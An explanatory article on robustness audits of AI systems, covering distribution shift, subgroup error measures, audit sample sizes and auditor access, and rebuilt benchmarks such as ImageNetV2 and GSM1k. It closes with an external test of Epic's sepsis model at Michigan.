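# Robustness audits of AI systems: performance on new data and across demographic subgroups

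## What a robustness audit tests

A robustness audit tests whether an AI system works on data that its developers did not use to build it, and whether it works about equally well for different groups of people. The system might be a hospital program that estimates which patients will fall seriously ill, or a police camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist. Such a system learns from examples called *training data*, and its developers then measure it on a *test set* of examples that they kept out of training. If both sets come from the same hospital in the same year, a good test score is weak evidence that the system will work at another hospital, or at the same one five years later. Any difference between the training data and the data the system is later used on is called a *distribution shift*. A *subgroup* is a part of the tested population that shares one or more traits, such as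 women over 60.

NIST, the US standards agency, follows an international standard in defining robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". This requires only that performance stay constant. As the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) points out, a model that does equally badly on its training data and on new data still counts as robust. Auditors therefore report how well a model performs as well as how much its performance drops on new data. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) separates robustness to "natural" changes in the data from robustness to "adversarial" ones, which somebody designs to make the model fail.

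### Three kinds of shift

Sometimes the mix of people or inputs changes. For example, a family might buy a voice assistant trained mostly on adult speech, and the children might do most of the talking. The correct transcription of a sentence hasn't changed, but far more of the speech now comes from the voices the assistant transcribes worst.

Sometimes the correct answer for the same input changes. A program that learned to price flats from 2019 sales will misprice the same flats today, because buyers now pay a different amount for a flat of the same size on the same street. The inputs are unchanged, so an auditor can't detect this shift by inspecting them and needs new answers, in this case recent sale prices.

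Sometimes only the way data is recorded changes. If a weather station switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius, the forecasting program receives 20 instead of 68 for the same weather. Fixing this takes one line of code once somebody notices, but a new brand of scanner or a reworded form can have the same effect and be much harder to spot.

Statisticians write X for the input and Y for the right answer. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation for differences between subgroups as well as between places. In "covariate shift", the distribution of X differs while the chance of each Y given X stays fixed, as with the voice assistant. In "outcome shift", the chance of Y given X differs, as with the flats. In what the paper calls "presentation shift", cases with the same Y give the model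 different inputs, as with the thermometer. These shifts usually occur together. A new hospital, for example, has different patients and different machines. Separating them is still useful because an auditor can correct a test result by arithmetic for a changed mix of inputs, but not for a changed relationship between X and Y.

### Measuring errors

Suppose a model estimates the risk of some illness for each of 500 patients, and doctors later establish who had it.

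| Predicted risk | Patients | Had the illness | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| 4% | 250 | 10 | 240 |
| All | 500 | 100 | 400 |

To act on the scores, the hospital picks a *threshold*, the score above which the system raises an alert. With a threshold of 50%, it alerts for the 100 patients in the top row. The *true positive rate* is the share of real cases the system catches, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, here 40 of 400, or 10%. Lowering the threshold to 10% adds alerts for the middle row, which raises the true positive rate to 90% and the false positive rate to 40% without changing the model. The better threshold depends on how harmful a missed illness is compared with a false alarm. Medical papers call the true positive rate "sensitivity" and 100% minus the false positive rate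 "specificity".

The *AUC* ("area under the curve") does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a model scores a random case above a random non-case, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 400 = 40,000 pairs of an ill and a healthy patient. The ill patient has the higher score in 28,800 of them, and the two tie in 8,400. The AUC is therefore (28,800 + 4,200) / 40,000, or about 0.83.

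*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and how often the event happens. A model can rank patients well and still overstate their risk. The model in the table is well calibrated in its lower rows, where 20% and 4% of patients fell ill, as predicted. In the top row, it predicted 80% but only 60% had the illness. If the developer relabelled that row "60%", the calibration would be perfect, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the patients would not change.

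Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is easier to understand but also easier to misread. At the 50% threshold the model is right for 420 of the 500 patients, or 84%, but a program that never raised an alert would be right for 80%. Accuracy also depends on how common the illness is. If half the patients were ill, accuracy would fall to 75%, even if the model still raised alerts for 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. For this reason *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) classes accuracy as a measure that depends on prevalence, and sensitivity, specificity and AUC as measures that do not.

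That independence holds only if the model gives ill people in both groups a similar spread of risk scores, and often it doesn't. A model might give everyone a risk of either 60% or 10%, with both figures exactly right in each group, and alert at 60%. If 50 of the 100 people in group one are at high risk, about 35 fall ill (30 + 5) and the model catches 30 of them, a true positive rate of 86%. If only 10 of the 100 people in group two are at high risk, about 15 fall ill (6 + 9) and the model catches 6, a rate of 40%. The false positive rates also differ, at 31% and 5%, even though the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups.

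Pfohl and colleagues prove that when groups differ in their underlying risks, even the best possible predictor will usually have unequal error rates across them. Equal error rates are therefore an unreliable sign of fairness. Auditors can still compare groups, but the researchers advise them to state why the groups might differ and to add comparisons that reweight the data so that people with similar inputs are compared with each other.

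*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a well-known dispute over the same choice of measure. It concerned COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups. Two analyses of the same data can support opposite conclusions if nobody has agreed beforehand which measure to use.

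### Averages and groups

A system that is 95% accurate for group A and 75% accurate for group B averages 93% on a test set that is 90% A and 10% B. Where the two groups are equal in number, it averages 85%, even though its accuracy for each group is the same as before.

The general rule is that the average error is the sum of each group's share times its error:

average error = (share₁ × error₁) + (share₂ × error₂) + … 

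If a model's error rate is 5% on one subgroup and 25% on another, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7% on a test set split 90/10 between them, and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 25 = 15% in an evenly split population.

The formula lets an auditor predict a system's average error at a new site. If B makes up 30% of the people there, the predicted error is 11%. If the auditor measures 16%, the changed mix explains the rise from 7% to 11%. The other five percentage points must have another cause, perhaps a different scanner, a changed relationship between input and answer, or chance if the sample was small.

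It also shows how a system can pass an audit while failing a group. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, works out the condition for a regulator who sets a single limit on the average error. The average stays under the limit as long as the group's share is smaller than

(limit − error of everyone else) / (error of the group − error of everyone else).

With a limit of 10% and the errors above, that is (10 − 5) / (25 − 5), or one quarter. The system will meet the limit anywhere that B is less than a quarter of the population, even though B's error rate is two and a half times the limit.

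This arithmetic treats each group's error as fixed, which is reasonable for a finished model. During training, though, the mix of groups also affects the errors. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated four groups. They gave TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tables of data, examples of which 90% came from two of the groups, then tested it on all four in equal numbers. Accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups, but the *worst-group performance*, the score of the lowest-scoring subgroup, was about 31%.

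The remedy is *disaggregated evaluation*, which means reporting performance for each subgroup as well as on average. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of a system that is right about all 90 members of one group and wrong about all 10 members of another, yet has an accuracy of 90%. The practice predates its use in AI. The US Food and Drug Administration required drug companies in 1998 to break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender. Car-safety testers introduced dummies with typically female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

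Both precedents appear in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), the proposal that made the practice familiar in machine learning. It asked developers to publish a one- or two-page document, called a model card, with every trained model. The card would state what the model is for, which thresholds it uses and how well it performs for each relevant group, with different instruments and in different surroundings. It would also report results for combinations of groups, since a model can perform tolerably for women and for Black people but badly for Black women. Evaluators now also break down language model results by type of task, user segment and demographic group.

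### How many cases an audit needs

A disaggregated result is reliable only if the test data are representative. *Representative test data* resemble the people and conditions the system will encounter in use, and include enough cases from each group to measure the system's performance on that group. These two requirements conflict because a random sample matches the population's proportions and so contains few members of small groups. Some laws now require representative test data.

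For a simple percentage, the usual formula for the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

where p is the expected accuracy and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval (a range built so that 95 in 100 such ranges contain the true value). To measure group B's 75% to within 5 points, an auditor needs 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 289 members of B. If B is a tenth of the population, a random sample has to contain about 2,890 people to include that many. deVadoss states the rule in general: the total grows in proportion to one over the group's share, so a guarantee for a group of 1% costs a hundred times the group's own audit. Combined traits reach such shares quickly. If half of B are women and a fifth of those women are over 60, then women over 60 in group B are 1% of the population, and the random sample has to grow to 28,900.

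*Stratified sampling* needs fewer cases. The auditor draws a set number from each group, say 289 from A and 289 from B. This over-represents B, so the plain average of the 578 cases would be 85%, which is wrong for a population that is nine-tenths A. To correct it, the auditor weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. In a town of 90,000 As and 10,000 Bs, each sampled A represents about 311 people and each sampled B about 35, and the weighted average is 93%.

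The margin of error on the overall average is about 2.3 points, only slightly wider than the 2.1 points for a purely random sample of the same size. That random sample would contain only about 58 members of group B, and the margin on the system's accuracy for them would be 11 points.

The weights are correct only if the auditor knows each case's chance of selection. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that companies often review conversations that drew a complaint or a flag, and nobody knows how likely a conversation is to draw one. They demonstrated the resulting error on chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. Larger samples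 narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing the error, so the intervals contained the true value far less often than the stated 95%.

When more cases can't be collected, Kawano and colleagues use a method from official statistics that moves each small group's estimate towards a pattern fitted to all the groups. The adjustment is larger for groups with fewer cases. It reduced the error on the two datasets where they could compare the estimates with the true values. The drawback for an audit is that a small group the system really does fail will look more like the other groups after smoothing, unless the fitted pattern already reflects what makes that group different.

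If an auditor tests 100 members of group B and finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 2.95% for 100 cases. The *rule of three* approximates this limit as 3/n. To support a claim that errors are rarer than 1%, the auditor therefore needs about 300 cases from the group with no errors. These cases must be independent, so thirty photographs of ten people do not count as thirty cases.

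Comparing groups requires a separate sample-size calculation based on *statistical power*, the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 95% and 85% accuracy, an auditor needs roughly 140 members of each group. For a gap between 95% and 90%, the auditor needs about 430. An audit with 40 people per group will often report "no significant difference" when there is a large one, so an auditor who wants to show that two groups fare equally well has to test for equivalence instead.

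Barocas and colleagues compare four sources of test cases. An existing dataset is cheap, but it may include almost nobody from the groups of interest and often lacks group labels. Auditors can balance data scraped from the web across groups, but the people in the data have rarely agreed to its use. Records from the system's own use resemble real conditions best, but groups that are rare in the population are also rare in the records. Collecting new data from volunteers solves most of these problems, but it costs so much that often only a rich developer can do it.

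### Who audits, and with what access

The literature describes four types of access to a system. An auditor with *black-box* access can submit inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, and *white-box* access gives the auditor the whole model. *Outside-the-box* access, a term from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), is access to contextual information from outside the model.

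The developer has all of this and knows the system best, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result and rarely publishes bad results.

A customer, such as a hospital that buys a risk score, may see little of the model but can test it on the people it will be used on. This matters because a test on some other population "can appear falsely successful", as *Moving beyond the benchmarks* says of health care. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 82% of US hospitals with predictive AI had checked it for accuracy in 2024, and 74% for bias. Fewer had checked all or most of their models, 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, in a survey that about half of those asked completed.

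Hired auditors usually work with grey-box access under contract. Holistic AI, one such firm, lets the client choose which risks to examine, and its robustness check covers shifted data and attacks. The weak point is funding, since the audited company pays for most third-party audits of algorithms, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI companies, would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. It would also let auditors define their own measures instead of only confirming the ones the company picked.

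Regulators can demand documents and logs, and sometimes the model itself. Their purpose also differs. An authority may inspect a system to gather evidence of an infringement, according to Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023), written for the EU's data protection board.

Outside researchers and journalists normally have only black-box access, but they have produced many of the best-known results, sometimes against the developer's wishes. Barocas and colleagues think their independence may make their findings more credible.

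*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a system and observing its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such black-box access as the minimum, and stresses that it can let auditors use one standard procedure on many different systems. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much access matters. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and had simulated auditors estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. The auditors varied in how many queries they could make, how much computing power they had and how far into the model they could see. Extra queries and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did.

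In a second task, the simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and access to the model's internals was decisive. Black-box testing may therefore be enough to measure a gap between groups when the company is honest, but a poor way to check whether the company is honest. The classifiers had only five inputs each, so the result is only suggestive for large systems. An accuracy audit also needs correct answers for its test cases, which even full access to the model does not provide.

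Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination with agreed roles that covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. Galdon Clavell's checklist is closer to that meaning. It starts with a model card, then covers the system's purpose, the people responsible for it and the means of redress for those it affects. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no independent outside auditor and resembled evaluations more than formal audits.

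No matter who runs the test, the developer must not see the test cases in advance. A developer who knows the cases can tune the product to them, and the score then no longer measures how the product will perform on other data. Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *AI Evaluation Authorities*, propose that a trusted organisation hold the test data, run each product on the organisation's own computers and release only summary findings. Textbooks tell students to lock the test set away until the model is finished, but Chadda and colleagues report that, in their experience with commercial products, companies frequently forget to do this.

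## Rebuilding a test set: ImageNet and school mathematics

Developers compare their models on *benchmarks*, public test sets that a whole field may reuse for ten years. These test sets can't be kept secret, and developers build each new model using design choices that happened to score well on them. To check whether the scores hold on new data, researchers can rebuild the test set. They collect new examples using the benchmark's original procedure, run the same models on both sets and compare the results.

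A model may score lower on the fresh examples for several reasons. Developers may have *overfitted* to the old test, tuning their models so closely to it that the gains don't carry over to new examples, or the old test questions may have leaked into the training data. In both cases the old score was too high. But the new examples may be harder, or the people who labelled them may have applied a different standard, and then the two scores measure different things.

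### ImageNet rebuilt

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" or "throne".

For ImageNet, the researchers searched Flickr, the photo site the original team had used, and kept only photographs uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals, because cars and phones have changed since. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to look at grids of 48 photographs and click on those that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who clicked on it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also contained photographs from the old test set, so the researchers could measure old and new ones in the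 same way.

Finally, they drew ten new photographs per class, matching the spread of selection frequencies in the old set. If 40% of the old goldfish photographs had a frequency between 60% and 80%, so did four of the ten new ones. After removing mislabelled images by hand, they had a test set of 10,000 photographs, now known as ImageNetV2. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from the same collection as the originals, and two of the researchers labelled them, a job paid students had done for the original set.

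Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop on ImageNet was equivalent to about five years of progress.

To find the cause, they split the fall into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on all images of the old kind) + (accuracy on the old kind − accuracy on the new kind) + (accuracy on the new kind − new score)

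The first bracket is overfitting to the old test set, the second is a distribution shift between the two collections, and the third is chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point at most. The researchers couldn't separate the other two using a single model's scores, so they compared models from across a decade. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the old test set. If overfitting were the cause, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new images, but it grew slightly. The best model beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old set and 28.2 on the new one.

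The ranking also hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th both times, while the top model slipped to third and the fourth rose to first. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple explanation in which every image has a difficulty, every model has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. If all the images become somewhat harder, every score drops but the order stays the same. On the *probit* scale, which converts percentages into standard deviations (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1), every model should drop by the same amount. The published scores come close to this. The best model drops by 0.36, AlexNet by 0.31, and a method from before the era of deep networks by 0.32.

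This is good evidence against the worst kind of overfitting, in which higher benchmark scores don't reflect real progress. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a milder kind that inflates every model's score by the same amount.

They also built two other versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs, changing only the rule for choosing them.

| How the ten images per class were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
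|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks published after AlexNet. The old test set had an average selection frequency of 71%, so workers found the matched images in the first row at least as easy to recognise as the old ones. It is therefore puzzling that the models lost almost 12 points on them.

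### Lucky photographs

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) solved most of the puzzle in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people in general would select a photograph. Eight or nine of the ten will occasionally select one that only half of all people would. Raw Flickr results contain many poor examples of their class, so a fair number of the new photographs with high scores had received them by chance. The old test photographs had already passed one screening, so their high scores were more often accurate. Matching the two sets on measured frequency therefore left the new set with more photographs whose scores were too high.

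The researchers compare this to flipping every coin in a pile ten times and keeping the ones that always land heads. About one fair coin in a thousand will pass. Those ten flips can't distinguish it from a two-headed coin, but another ten almost certainly would.

In a simplified version of their model, a rebuilt set is a blend of photographs like those in the old test set and photographs like the raw search results. With n workers per photograph, the share resembling the old set is n / (n + k), where k depends on how much the raw photographs vary in quality. If k is 4, that share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty, and no finite number of workers brings it to 100%.

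Engstrom and colleagues then showed the images to 40 workers each. The old photographs had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new ones were harder to recognise. These workers had passed a stricter screening than the first group, which might have affected the comparison, so the researchers also repeated the matching with the original clicks, using five workers per image instead of ten. The fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

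Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker frequencies reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies based on 40 workers are still noisy, and the researchers' fullest correction for that noise left a drop of 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. About eight of the original twelve points therefore came from how the new photographs were chosen. The rest could be due to overfitting or some other difference between the collections, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The correction applies only to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old and new pictures that were hardest for the models, so the added difficulty there seems to affect only machines.

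A new test set can also contain a different mix of cases. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested fake-news detectors on articles about topics absent from their training data. The best detector's precision (the share of its flags that were right) fell from 99% to 70%. The kind of article it was meant to flag made up 46% of the old test set but only 12% of the new one. The share of these articles it caught fell from 99% to 95%, and its false positive rate rose from about 0.6% to 5.5%. With the new error rates and the old mix of articles, its precision would have been about 94%. The changed mix therefore accounts for about 24 of the 29 points lost, and the detector's higher error rates account for the rest.

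### Accuracy on the line

Models often keep their ranking on new data, as they did on the rebuilt sets. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data. On the probit scale, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in scores on the rebuilt test set. It explained 98.4% for satellite photographs taken some years after the training images, where each model was scored on the world region where it did worst. Old and new types of model lay on the same line, and more training moved a model along it.

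If this held everywhere, auditing would be much easier. A hospital could pick the model with the best published score and expect it to perform best on its own patients too. It would still have to test the model on those patients to learn how well it performs, since scores on new data seldom equal the published ones.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The most worrying is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which models have to find tumours. The slides come from several hospitals, whose laboratories stain and scan them differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

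One reason is that models learn shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives an example in which most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a model may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. Relying on grass raises the model's score when cows stand on grass and lowers it when they stand on a beach. In principle, a model can therefore improve on old data while getting worse on new data.

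Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this on the tumour slides. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten trained networks, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better at the old hospitals did worse at the new one. The pattern disappeared when the researchers plotted only the ten-pass versions of all ten networks together, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They found similar reversals in four of five other datasets. In these cases, a developer who keeps whichever version scores best on the old data would discard the one that works best elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training examples can also cause this reversal when the data contain many irrelevant features.

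Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line appears so often because of how the tests are designed. In most popular benchmarks for distribution shift, they argue, relying on shortcuts doesn't hurt a model's accuracy on the new data. For example, a model that recognizes cows by the grass around them can still do well if the cows in the new photographs are also on grass. A good result on such a benchmark therefore reveals little about how much a model depends on shortcuts.

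Averages can also hide a reversal within the new data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell normal images from abnormal ones, then tested them on a fifth collection. Across all 71,433 new images, the models that did better on the old data also did better on the new, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal). An algorithm that searched for the images on which this relation was weakest found 55,000, or 77%, on which the correlation was −0.60. The models that were better overall did worse on some patients, including those with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

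A model can be less accurate than another on three quarters of a test set and still be more accurate overall. Suppose that a weaker model classifies 62 of 75 images correctly in the first group and 10 of 25 in the second, while a stronger model classifies 60 and 20 correctly. Overall, the stronger model is right on 80% of the images and the weaker one on 72%.

An algorithm searching for a reversal will tend to find one, so the researchers measured the correlation on models that had played no part in the search. They also checked that random subsets kept the positive relation and that the hardest images showed almost none. These checks make a fluke unlikely. However, a correlation shows the direction of a relation but not its size, so the stronger models may lose only a point or two on these images. In a benchmark of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest clearly reversed subset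 was only 6% of the images. The reversal also disappeared for general-purpose models that connect images with text and had no special training on these datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because the old and new images may both have been unlike those models' training data, or both may have been in it.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports tests on data from several sources, in which the link between a case's source and its correct answer changed after training. A model's worst-group accuracy before the change was a poor guide to its worst-group accuracy afterwards, whereas the size of the change predicted the later accuracy well. The comparison covered only five training runs, too few to rule out a moderate relation between worst-group accuracy before and after the change.

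### School mathematics rewritten

Language models made the problem of old test sets worse, because developers train them on vast amounts of web text, where people post benchmark questions with their answers. Developers try to filter these out, typically by deleting any text that shares long runs of words with a known test, but a paraphrase or translation can get through.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the rebuilding method to GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem takes a few steps of basic arithmetic. The researchers, who work at the training-data company Scale AI, had people write new problems without any help from AI. The writers saw three GSM8k examples and aimed for a set number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing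 the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team selected 1,205 of these for the new set, GSM1k, so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

The mathematics team took more care than the ImageNet team to show that its new questions were no harder than the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Only 14 people took each timed test, so a small difference in difficulty could have gone unnoticed. Two language models that predate GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both sets, but models that old can solve very few such problems.

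The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and of the French company Mistral's models did worse on them, while the leading models of 2024, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. School arithmetic no longer separates strong models, but the study's method of distinguishing memorising from reasoning is still useful.

A model that had only memorised answers would fail on unpublished problems, and none of the models did. Phi-2 lost 6%, so its old score was inflated, but it could still do arithmetic. It solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

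Zhang and colleagues also looked for direct signs of memorisation. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and tends to assign a higher one to text from its training data. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the old test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities also tended to have larger drops in accuracy on the new set, which suggests that some had been trained on the old questions.

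The relation was loose, however. One of the models with the largest drops in accuracy assigned fairly low probability to the old questions. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded solutions step by step, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the right solutions leaked through the grader. The Llemma models' public training data included a few of the test questions, yet their accuracy was almost as high on the new questions. Developers can also overfit without any leak, by training on problems written to resemble the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

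The leading models may have done about as well on the new problems because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them before. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the company's only model whose score did not fall, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from only one company.

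### Looking for leaks

Writing a thousand new questions is expensive, so researchers have also tried to detect whether existing ones leaked into training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M, 2026) used two methods on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The first searched for matching text and classed 13.8% of the questions as leaked, which raised the models' scores by an estimated 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the subject. The second hid a word or an answer option and asked six models to fill it in. A model can't work out the exact wording of a wrong option from the question, so one that supplies it has probably seen the question before. By this measure, 72.5% of the questions showed signs of having been memorised.

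The true figure could lie between the two or outside them. A text search misses paraphrases and any page it doesn't cover. The guessing test can raise false alarms because some answer options follow a pattern. If the first three are 10, 20 and 30, the fourth is probably 40. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran a similar test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three correctly guessed hidden parts of established benchmarks much more often than hidden parts of newly generated questions. They sometimes guessed right on the new questions too, which they can't have memorised. A guessing rate is therefore informative mainly when an auditor can compare it with the rate on unseen questions of the same type.

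Leakage has persisted as models have improved. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported that leakage had worsened sharply within a single month and now affects base models as well as finished products.

### Tests with new questions

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by using questions that are newer than the models. *MathArena* (2025) takes problems from human mathematics competitions soon after they are held. Its first round tested more than 50 language models on 162 problems from seven competitions in 2025. The models had made substantial progress on problems that could not have been in their training data, and the results confirmed that leakage had inflated scores on older benchmarks.

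The drawback is that a single competition might supply only 30 problems. If a model solves 80% of them, the margin of error is 14 points, which is too wide to detect a fall like those on GSM1k. The problems are also new only once, since models trained the following year may have the solutions in their training data.

Other benchmarks rely on secrecy. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k and promised to release it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Once a test is public, developers can work toward a higher score on it. Makers of face-analysis software, for example, improved their results on the same photographs auditors had used to fault them. But even a secret test becomes a little less secret each time someone runs it on a company's model, because the questions pass through that company's computers.

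FrontierMath is a mostly secret collection of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in its hardest tier. Later that year, Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of a revised version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain such large gains on unpublished problems. Current models can solve new mathematics problems, including ones far harder than those in GSM1k.

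## Hospital risk scores tested on outside patients

A hospital that buys a risk score can test it on its own patients. It can't rebuild the developer's test set the way the ImageNet researchers did, because the patient records are private. Medical researchers use the term *external validation* for testing a model on data from a place or period not used to build it.

The best-known example concerns sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose records software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model to warn doctors. The Epic Sepsis Model adds up weighted items from the patient's record, including any antibiotics, and produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic built it with 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems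 and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

### The Michigan test

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital, which had not supplied any of Epic's data. They counted a stay as a sepsis case if it met a federal surveillance definition, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's figure.

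The team raised an alert whenever the score reached 6. Per 1,000 hospital stays, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| All | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model missed two thirds of the cases, and only one alert in eight was correct. Its 181 alerts caught 22 cases, whereas 181 random alerts would have caught about 12.

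Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's objection that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but not missed cases, and it would not have changed the AUC.

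Epic added that the model is meant to find patients whom staff would otherwise overlook, and that it would probably have found 183 of them at Michigan. These patients had sepsis, set off an alert, and had not received antibiotics in time. They make up about 5 of every 1,000 hospital stays, and staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find each one.

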